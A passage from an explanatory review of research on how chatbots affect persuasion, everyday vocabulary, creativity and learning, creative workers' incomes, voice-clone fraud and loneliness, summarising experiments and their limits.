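AI can also help people get on with each other. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* describes an experiment with 219 pairs of people, some of whom could send replies suggested by Google's software. Participants thought less of partners they suspected of using the suggestions, but actual use improved how people saw each other. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, reports a randomised trial in which AI suggestions helped people respond with more empathy to others who wanted emotional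 support. Those who had struggled most to do this benefited most. So the effect of AI help on a relationship may depend largely on whether the other person finds out.

### Persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot can change someone's mind even when it says it is an AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. The fear is that whoever controls such a system could hold millions of conversations at once and shift public opinion with claims nobody checks.

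*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A chat with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message from the same model did, and between 36% and 42% of the chat's effect remained a month later.

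Giving the chatbots information about the participant made them less than half a point more persuasive, though many people had expected AI to persuade by exploiting personal data. Other changes had larger effects, and most of them made the chatbots less accurate.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to argue with facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 | With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions |
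| Have a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 | Share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points |
| Replace the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.5 | Share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |
| Use ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | Larger models were more accurate if they had all had the same further training |

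These changes seem to work largely by increasing the number of factual claims in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, and models that made more claims got more of them wrong. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims without being significantly more persuasive. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by about 16 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A campaign that cared only about persuading people could therefore spread many false claims without meaning to.

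Those experiments didn't include human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026, since revised) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. Its four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. Three of the experiments measured political attitudes.

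| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place.

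The AI's main advantage was speed. It sent an average of 294 words almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at a debater's length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This suggests that the AI won more through volume than through eloquence or psychological insight. Participants were hardly more likely to think a persuader dishonest when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false.

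In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, a chat with the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and a chat with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, but they may have been less persuasive by text than they are in person.

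The effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the attitude experiments rated the issues again. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The follow-up is weaker evidence than the main experiments because the researchers had not registered a plan for it in advance.

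A lasting shift of two points could decide a close election if every voter had such a conversation, but most voters wouldn't agree to one. This is Chen and colleagues' main reason for scepticism. In two experiments with 10,417 people, they found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. On college fees for immigrants, both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. But when they advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot, only 73 of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement sent at least two messages.

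They estimated that winning a vote would cost between $48 and $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertising. These estimates assume that a video has only 1% of its experimental effect in the real world, while a chatbot keeps all of its effect. The median expert they consulted estimated 14% for video. At 14%, their method gives a cost of about $7 per vote for video, much less than for a chatbot.

This argument applies better to campaigns that must find an audience than to companies whose chatbots already have one. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for. Their experiments don't show how much influence this gives developers, because the researchers told the models to persuade and mostly measured the effect of single conversations.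 The larger claim about democracy needs evidence on whether the effects of repeated, everyday conversations add up. It also needs a comparison with what people would otherwise have read or heard, since much ordinary political advocacy is misleading too.

Persuasive chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. In 2026 Luettgau and colleagues reported that chatbots increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet did. But Costello and colleagues reported the same year that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Whether a chatbot corrects or spreads false beliefs therefore seems to depend heavily on who writes its instructions.

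### Chatbot words in human speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words unusually often, including "delve", "meticulous" and "boast". After its release in November 2022, these words spread quickly through scientific writing, but that could simply mean that scientists were pasting in ChatGPT's sentences. Because unscripted speech can't be pasted, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for the words in podcasts (*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, 2024). The current version of their study covers 737,083 hours of conversation, with episodes up to April 2026, and uses software to exclude recordings that sound scripted.

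Words go in and out of fashion anyway, so Yakura and colleagues had to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. They took words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and combined them in whatever proportions best reproduced the history of "delve" before the release. The estimate for month *t* is

*ŷ*(*t*) = *w*₁*y*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*y*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ(*t*),

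where each *y* is the share of episodes that contain one of the comparison words, and the weights *w* are never negative and add up to 1. After the release, any gap between the real figure and the estimate is the effect they attribute to ChatGPT. This is known as the synthetic control method. As a check, they applied the same procedure to the comparison words, to see how often a gap that large appears by chance.

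Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the use of "delve" on science and technology podcasts was about 44% above the estimate for a world without ChatGPT. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, weak in a general sample and absent in sports podcasts. This pattern fits the word spreading first among people who used ChatGPT or read its output. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. Yakura and colleagues found no such jump when they repeated the analysis with false release dates from earlier years, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the rise.

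In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) reached a similar result with a simpler method. They compared 22 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology, before and after 2022. Of the 20 AI-associated words that appeared, 14 became more common, while 87 synonyms showed no significant overall change. But only five of those 14 increases were statistically significant, and "crucial" and "realm", which chatbots also overuse, became significantly rarer. A comparison of two periods can't show when a change began, and Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused it.

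An experiment gives more direct evidence of cause. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 3% had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, but a chatbot can talk to hundreds of millions of people.

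Sceptics can reply that the changes are tiny, since "delve" made up only about four words in a million in Anderson and colleagues' podcasts even after its rise. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) makes a similar point about scientific writing. It reports that 796 of 14,484 common words surged after 2022, but calls them negligible beside the tens of millions of distinct words in its data. That comparison understates the change, because about one in 18 common words surged and most of those millions must be names, symbols and rare words.

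The effect also varies between sites. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) examined 3.8 million answers on a network of question-and-answer sites. The use of 56 words associated with chatbots rose about 14% above its earlier trend, twice the largest rise among 1,000 lists of equally common words. But on the third of sites where users edited their answers most, the chatbot words did not rise compared with similar words. Liu could not see who had used a chatbot, so people on those sites may have edited the words out or used chatbots less.

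The history of "delve" is also evidence that machines are not simply taking over the language. Its use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. By early 2026 it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology and 35% below in the general sample. By then many people recognised the word as a mark of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, stayed more common.

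None of this yet shows homogenisation, a loss of variety across many people's speech. Yakura and colleagues warn of it, but they found no matching decline in the words that ChatGPT avoids, and a speaker who starts using "delve" has, if anything, a larger vocabulary. To demonstrate homogenisation, researchers would have to show that people's speech is becoming more alike overall. They would need further evidence to show that people's ideas are converging too.

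The favourite words probably have a technical origin. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research that traces them to the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. Anderson and colleagues treat the overuse as a mild misalignment between models and their users, though they admit the term becomes ambiguous if the raters liked those words. Developers can retrain a model to drop a particular word, as OpenAI's experience with "delve" suggests. But a model with hundreds of millions of users will always have some habits of speech, and retraining it may only change which ones its users pick up.

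## Effects on creativity and thinking

Leo XIV and Eisikovits worry that people who leave creative and mental work to machines will get worse at it, which is a deeper change than picking up a word like "delve" that a writer can easily drop. To test this, researchers have to measure separately how good one person's work is, how much everyone's work varies, and what a person can still do without the tool. A teacher who reads an excellent essay written with a chatbot learns little about whether the student could write another one alone, or whether thirty classmates have handed in much the same essay.

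### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some writers had no help, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that AI was involved.

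Access to five AI-generated ideas raised ratings of stories' novelty by 8.1% and of their "usefulness", which meant roughly how publishable they were, by 9%. Writers who had scored low on a test of verbal creativity gained most. Readers judged their stories up to 26.6% better written, which put them level with the most creative writers, whom the ideas hardly helped. But the stories by writers with access to AI were more alike.

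Doshi and Hauser measured likeness with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|),

where |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. If each text had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96.

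Access to AI ideas made the very short stories in the study modestly more alike. Each story's score was its similarity to the average vector of the other stories in its group, multiplied by 100. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Scores for stories written without AI spanned 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range.

Looking for copied wording would miss much of the sameness in AI writing. *Echoes in AI* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4 continuing a short story by Kafka. None of the continuations repeats Kafka's text, so a test for copying would class them all as novel, although human readers find them conventional and lacking in variety. Comparing embeddings has a different weakness, because a shared style can make texts about different things look alike.

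*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 ideas for student products from people with 200 from GPT-4. GPT-4's ideas were more alike, with an average similarity between 0.41 and 0.43, compared with 0.22 for the people's ideas. After a language model rephrased all 400 ideas to even out the style, 80% to 90% of the gap remained. But when potential customers said what they would buy, GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the people's to rank in the top tenth.

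Those ideas came from GPT-4 alone. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier experiments on people working with AI. AI help raised their creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores normally spread) and lowered the diversity of their ideas by 0.86. The gain becomes indistinguishable from zero when certain studies are left out, and it came from laypeople more than from academics or business professionals. The loss of diversity rests on only six results from four studies, but the effect stayed clearly negative whichever one Holzner and colleagues left out.

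Something similar may be happening in science. *AI and jobs* (2025) cites an analysis of 67.9 million research papers as evidence that AI methods help individual scientists but narrow the range of topics scientists study as a group.

### The arithmetic of shared plots

An invented example shows how writers can gain while variety shrinks. A magazine receives stories from a thousand writers, who know five plots and are equally likely to choose any of them. The probability that two stories share a plot is

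5 × 0.20² = 0.20.

Half the writers then ask a chatbot for a plot, and it gives them all the same one. That plot now turns up in 60% of the stories, because 50% come from the chatbot's users and another 10% from writers who would have chosen it anyway. Each of the other four plots turns up in 10%. The probability that two stories share a plot becomes

0.60² + 4 × 0.10² = 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40.

The effective number of plots is one divided by this probability. It is the number of equally common plots that would give the same amount of repetition, and it falls from 5 to 2.5 even though all five plots are still in use.

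If the suggested plot raises a story's mark from six to seven, every writer who uses it benefits and nobody else's mark falls. But readers get less variety. Someone who reads ten of these stories will find 3.6 different plots on average, compared with 4.5 before the chatbot. Doshi and Hauser liken this to a social dilemma, in which each person does what is best for herself and the group ends up worse off. Their raters read only six stories each, so they could hardly have tired of a plot that was spreading through hundreds of stories.

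Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, work out how variety changes as more people use the same AI. If *x* is the share of people who use it, the diversity of everyone's work is

*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)² *D*(unaided) + *x*² *D*(aided) + 2*x*(1 − *x*) *D*(between).

Each *D* on the right is the average difference between two texts, either both by unaided writers, both by AI users, or one of each. If "difference" means having different plots, *D*(*x*) is one minus the probability of a shared plot, which statisticians call the Gini–Simpson index. For the magazine, the formula gives these results.

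| Writers who take the chatbot's plot | Probability that two stories share a plot | Effective number of plots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| All | 1.00 | 1 |

The first users barely reduce variety, so an editor might not notice the change until the habit was well established. By the same formula, a chatbot could also increase variety. If it proposed a sixth plot that nobody else would have thought of, and one writer in six used it, all six plots would be equally common and the effective number would rise to 6.

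Nguyen and colleagues tested this with short stories and scientific hypotheses, collecting 50 texts for each task and each way of dividing the work between people and AI. Variety fell fastest when people copied the AI's text. When the AI supplied ideas and people did the writing, variety at full adoption was slightly lower than without AI for stories, and higher for hypotheses. However, they simulated adoption by mixing texts from separate groups. Real authors can see what others are publishing, and some will avoid a plot that everyone else is using.

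### Can developers restore variety?

The magazine lost variety because the chatbot gave everyone the same suggestion, and a developer could change that. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having the AI write plots as ten different characters. Stories based on those plots were as varied as stories by people working alone. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied when the AI asked them questions, but sometimes became less varied when it made suggestions.

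People can also keep AI's output from becoming repetitive. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) describes networks that produced stories over many rounds. Stories from AI-only networks were the most varied at first but became steadily less diverse, and networks of people and AI together ended with the greatest variety.

Terwiesch and colleagues pooled ideas from four companies' models. On the study's diversity scale, the pooled ideas scored 0.763 and people's ideas scored 0.773, a difference that was not statistically significant. No single model's ideas scored as close to people's, and one OpenAI model, o3-mini, repeatedly suggested desk organisers.

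Pooling works only while the companies' models differ. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and calculated the distance between answers from different companies' models as one minus their cosine similarity. On a test of unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On a more varied set of requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

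Terwiesch and colleagues found that most newer models produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4. Even so, one model's varied ideas can overlap with those of a competing model. The newest model in the pool dates from February 2025, so pooling ideas from different models may work less well now.

### What people can do without the tool

Better design of the AI may not help people who have already picked up its habits. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks for five days, some with ChatGPT and some without. When the ChatGPT group worked alone on the seventh and thirtieth days, their creative performance had returned to its original level, but their ideas were still unusually alike. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports a similar after-effect among people who had been given AI-generated strategies for coming up with ideas. The findings suggest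 people had absorbed a way of approaching the task, though 61 students are too few to settle how long this lasts.

The students had not become less creative than before, an outcome that is easy to confuse with dependence. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. For example, someone who stores phone numbers on her phone no longer has to remember them. She has suffered a lasting loss only if her memory is now worse than it would otherwise have been. A student who has a chatbot do his exercises can also fail to learn a new skill.

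The preprint *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) drew public attention to lasting cognitive loss. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. According to *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity across brain networks for memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of these differences persisted when the ChatGPT users later wrote unaided, an effect the researchers called "cognitive debt".

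*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that only 18 participants remained for the last session, and only some of them were ChatGPT users now writing without it. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative interpretation in the preprint *Comment on*. Low brain connectivity during assisted writing would also be expected if people were handing some of the work to ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that their brains have got worse at writing.

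Lee and colleagues (2025) found evidence of offloading at work. They surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 tasks they had done with generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. These findings rely on the workers' own accounts of their thinking, and it can be sensible to check a reliable tool less often. The survey also did not measure what the workers could do without AI.

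Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did measure this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Their trial included nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers. The rest had only their usual books and notes.

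KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports the main results of a trial by Bastani and colleagues. Pupils with GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot, solved 48% more practice problems than those with no AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test without it. Pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127% more and did about as well on the test as those with no AI. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch". The trial is good evidence that getting answers on demand can stop pupils from learning, but it wasn't designed to test whether they lost abilities they already had.

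Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for effects on effort as well as skill. In three experiments with 1,222 people, they gave some participants an AI assistant and then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, participants who had used the assistant solved 57% of fraction problems after losing it, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. But the rules for excluding weak participants probably exaggerated the gap, because someone who couldn't do fractions could stay in the study by copying the AI's answers.

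The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the groups did not differ significantly overall in how often they skipped problems. Liu and colleagues then divided the AI group by how people said they had used the assistant.

| Use of AI during practice | Solved afterwards without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant available | 77% | 7% |
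| Mainly for direct answers | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarifications | 76% | 5% |
| Had the assistant but did not use it | 89% | 7% |

Six in ten of those with the assistant used it mainly for answers. The groups had done about equally well in the initial test, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less from the start. Pay didn't depend on getting the answers right, which made skipping easy. The people without AI had also just worked on 11 problems on their own. The AI users' lack of that practice could explain much of the gap, even if they didn't lose any ability.

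Longer studies give mixed results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision. Students with AI did better on an unaided test straight afterwards and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The advantage lasted among those who used AI as a tutor but faded among those who let it write for them. Students with AI also spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information, which may be why they learned more.

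Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI showed a lasting fall in performance. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the longest record, which comes from ALEKS, a commercial mathematics platform. According to *PAUSE*'s summary, the research covers 3.2 million interactions over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and they did worse on those kinds in later supervised tests. Since this isn't a randomised trial, other changes in students' habits could have contributed. Four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS and so has a commercial interest in how students study.

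There is less evidence that people who already have a skill get worse at it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Differences between the patients might explain part of the fall, but this result is closer to what people mean by deskilling than anything in the classroom trials.

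*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) suggests that such losses could compound, as students who delegate more become less able to work alone and so delegate even more. This remains a conjecture. If it were right, longer use should do more harm, but *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools results from many studies, found no significant link between the length of use and what students learned. The lack of a link is only weak evidence against the conjecture, especially since few studies last long enough for the effect to build up.

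### Calculators, writing and tutors

The fear that calculators would ruin arithmetic is a modern counterpart to Socrates' complaint about writing. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hold pupils back. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but only about a tool that teachers introduced after pupils had learned the basics.

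A pupil with a calculator must also still decide what to multiply, whereas a chatbot can read the question, choose the method and explain the answer. An essay in Social Europe argues that people understand a subject by doing the thinking themselves, and compares AI to performance-enhancing drugs, which improve results now and harm the user later. The comparison goes too far, because long-term studies have not yet established the harm it assumes. People also don't need to understand everything. An accountant loses little by letting AI write her holiday itinerary, but she can't do her job if she can no longer tell whether a balance sheet makes sense.

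The tutoring trials are a better reply because they show that students can use AI and still do the work themselves. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a university physics course in which students learned more from an AI tutor than from active classroom teaching. In the 274-person experiment described in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, people who received mathematics hints from ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with less than 2% for those without help. They did about as well as people who received hints from human tutors. The title of *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain on a larger scale.

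Together with GPT Tutor, these trials are strong evidence that good design can prevent the harm to learning, at least in the short term. It is less certain whether the benefits last. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that human tutors approved the great majority of an AI tutor's draft messages unchanged, but calls for studies that follow students for months.

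As in Amina's case, a good tutor also has to compete with chatbots that just give the answer. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites a survey of science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut. A school can choose the software for its lessons, but not what pupils use at home.

### Creative workers' livelihoods

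People who make a living from creative work can lose work even if their skills haven't declined. Terwiesch and colleagues estimate that a new idea usually costs a company tens to hundreds of dollars, including meetings, travel and overheads, while a language model can produce another for almost nothing. A client who wants a passable slogan or a picture for a newsletter may no longer need to hire anyone.

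Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that advertisements for writing and coding jobs on an online freelancing platform fell by 21% after ChatGPT's release, relative to jobs that AI was less able to do. After image generators appeared, advertisements for image work fell by 17%. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI. People who had lost work may have been more likely to answer the survey, and small freelance jobs are easier to replace than a novelist's next book. But both sets of figures concern early systems, which were less capable than today's.

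These losses involve no malfunction, and more capable models would probably increase them. Many creative workers also object that companies trained the models on their work without asking or paying them. Customers benefit from lower prices, and amateurs can now make things they couldn't before. The weaker writers in Doshi and Hauser's study caught up with the stronger ones, which helps the weaker writers but reduces what the stronger ones can charge.

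Lost income could also reduce variety and skill. Illustrators often learn their trade on small commissions, and someone who can't pay the rent that way may never develop a style of her own. Experiments on variety can't detect this loss, because researchers pay every participant to take part.

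## Effects on identity and relationships

Writers who warn that AI threatens human identity can mean several things. A person's identity includes the face and voice others recognise her by, and someone who copies them can act in her name. For Leo XIV, it also includes a self that she develops through other people, so she may lose something if a chatbot replaces them. And it includes her own judgements, which she gives up if she lets software decide what she thinks of her sister. These harms can occur separately. A fraudster can use a cloned voice to cheat someone who has never used a chatbot, and a person with many close friends may still let a chatbot decide what she thinks of them.

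### Cloned voices and faces

A voice clone is a computer-generated voice that imitates a particular person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested whether listeners could tell clones from real recordings. Listeners judged a clone and the original voice to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. They identified AI-generated voices as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

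People seem to do no better with faces. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined results from 56 papers and found an average accuracy of 53% for images and 57% for videos, neither clearly better than guessing. In an earlier experiment (Nightingale and Farid, 2022), 315 people tried to tell photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones and got 48% right. That experiment shows that software can generate convincing faces of people who don't exist, which is easier than copying a particular person well enough to fool their family.

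The same caution applies to voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* used speakers whom the listeners had never met, and it points out that people have detailed memories of how their partners and close friends sound. A clone that fools a stranger may therefore not fool someone who knows the speaker well. However, a father who hears his daughter sobbing on a bad line is less able to concentrate on whether the voice is real than someone in a listening test, because he is thinking about her.

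Fraudsters already make such calls. The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its figures for 2025, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI listed 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, an average of about $40,000 each. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that older adults lost $352 million of the total, and mentions cloned voices in "family in distress" calls among the methods.

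However, investment scams account for most of the AI-related losses, at $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Some of these scams use forged videos of well-known people, but others may involve only a fake profile or a well-written message. The FBI thinks its figures may be too low, since victims can't always tell that a criminal used AI. The figures could also be too high in places, because PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* describes them as covering complaints that contained references to AI, and a victim who blames AI may be mistaken.

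AI-related losses made up about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that people reported losing to internet crime that year. IC3, the FBI centre that collects the complaints, reported losses of $797.9 million to criminals posing as government officials and $929 million to romance and other confidence fraud. Both kinds of fraud existed long before voice cloning, so these figures can't show how much AI has added to them.

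Fraud statistics also leave out much of the harm to identity. The daughter whose voice a fraudster copied may lose no money, and the same is true of a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video. Both have lost control over what other people hear or see them do. These are cases of misuse, so they show that AI can do serious harm without malfunctioning, but they don't support Leo's larger claim that ordinary use changes what people are like.

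### Chatbots as company

Evidence for that larger claim would have to come from people who use chatbots willingly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or whatever the participant liked). A personal prompt might ask for help reflecting on what the participant was grateful for, and an impersonal one might ask how historical events influenced technology.

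On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial can't show that the chatbot caused either change, because everyone had one and the season or holidays could have had the same effect. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable. At average levels of use, people who talked to either voice were a little less lonely than those who typed, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, meaning they felt less need for it and less distress without it. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. The more human-sounding and intimate versions therefore did not create the most dependence, contrary to what critics of simulated friendship might have expected.

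Fang and colleagues also found that participants who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. This held after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial scores. Daily use averaged about five minutes, with a maximum of nearly 28. But participants chose how long to talk, so the chatbot may have made heavy users lonelier, lonely people may have talked to it more, or some other change in their lives may have caused both.

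Adjusting for starting scores doesn't rule out the last two explanations. Suppose 100 people all begin with a loneliness score of 2. During the month, 20 of them go through a break-up, their scores rise to 3 and they start talking to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day. The other 80 stay at 2 and talk for 4 minutes a day. The heavy users finish the month one point lonelier than the light users, although the chatbot hasn't affected anyone. To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to decide at random who talks for longer.

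Several experiments have randomly assigned people a chatbot to talk to, and some found that it helps. De Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *AI companions reduce loneliness*, reported that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. They also found a benefit over a week. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults who lived alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved in the robot group compared with the others. In interviews, participants credited both the robot's company and the return of a daily routine, so a machine that offered less company might have achieved part of the effect.

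Other trials found no lasting benefit. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. Every day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although the researchers had designed it to be an ideal supportive friend.

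Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested whether using a companion chatbot for three weeks would help or harm people's relationships. They had 183 people either chat with one every day or play word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is some evidence that companion chatbots are not inherently addictive, at least for people assigned to use one in a study.

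These findings can all be true if a chat relieves loneliness for a while without making someone less lonely in general. The effect may also depend on what other company is available. University students have thousands of potential friends nearby, whereas an older person living alone may have nobody to talk to on most days.

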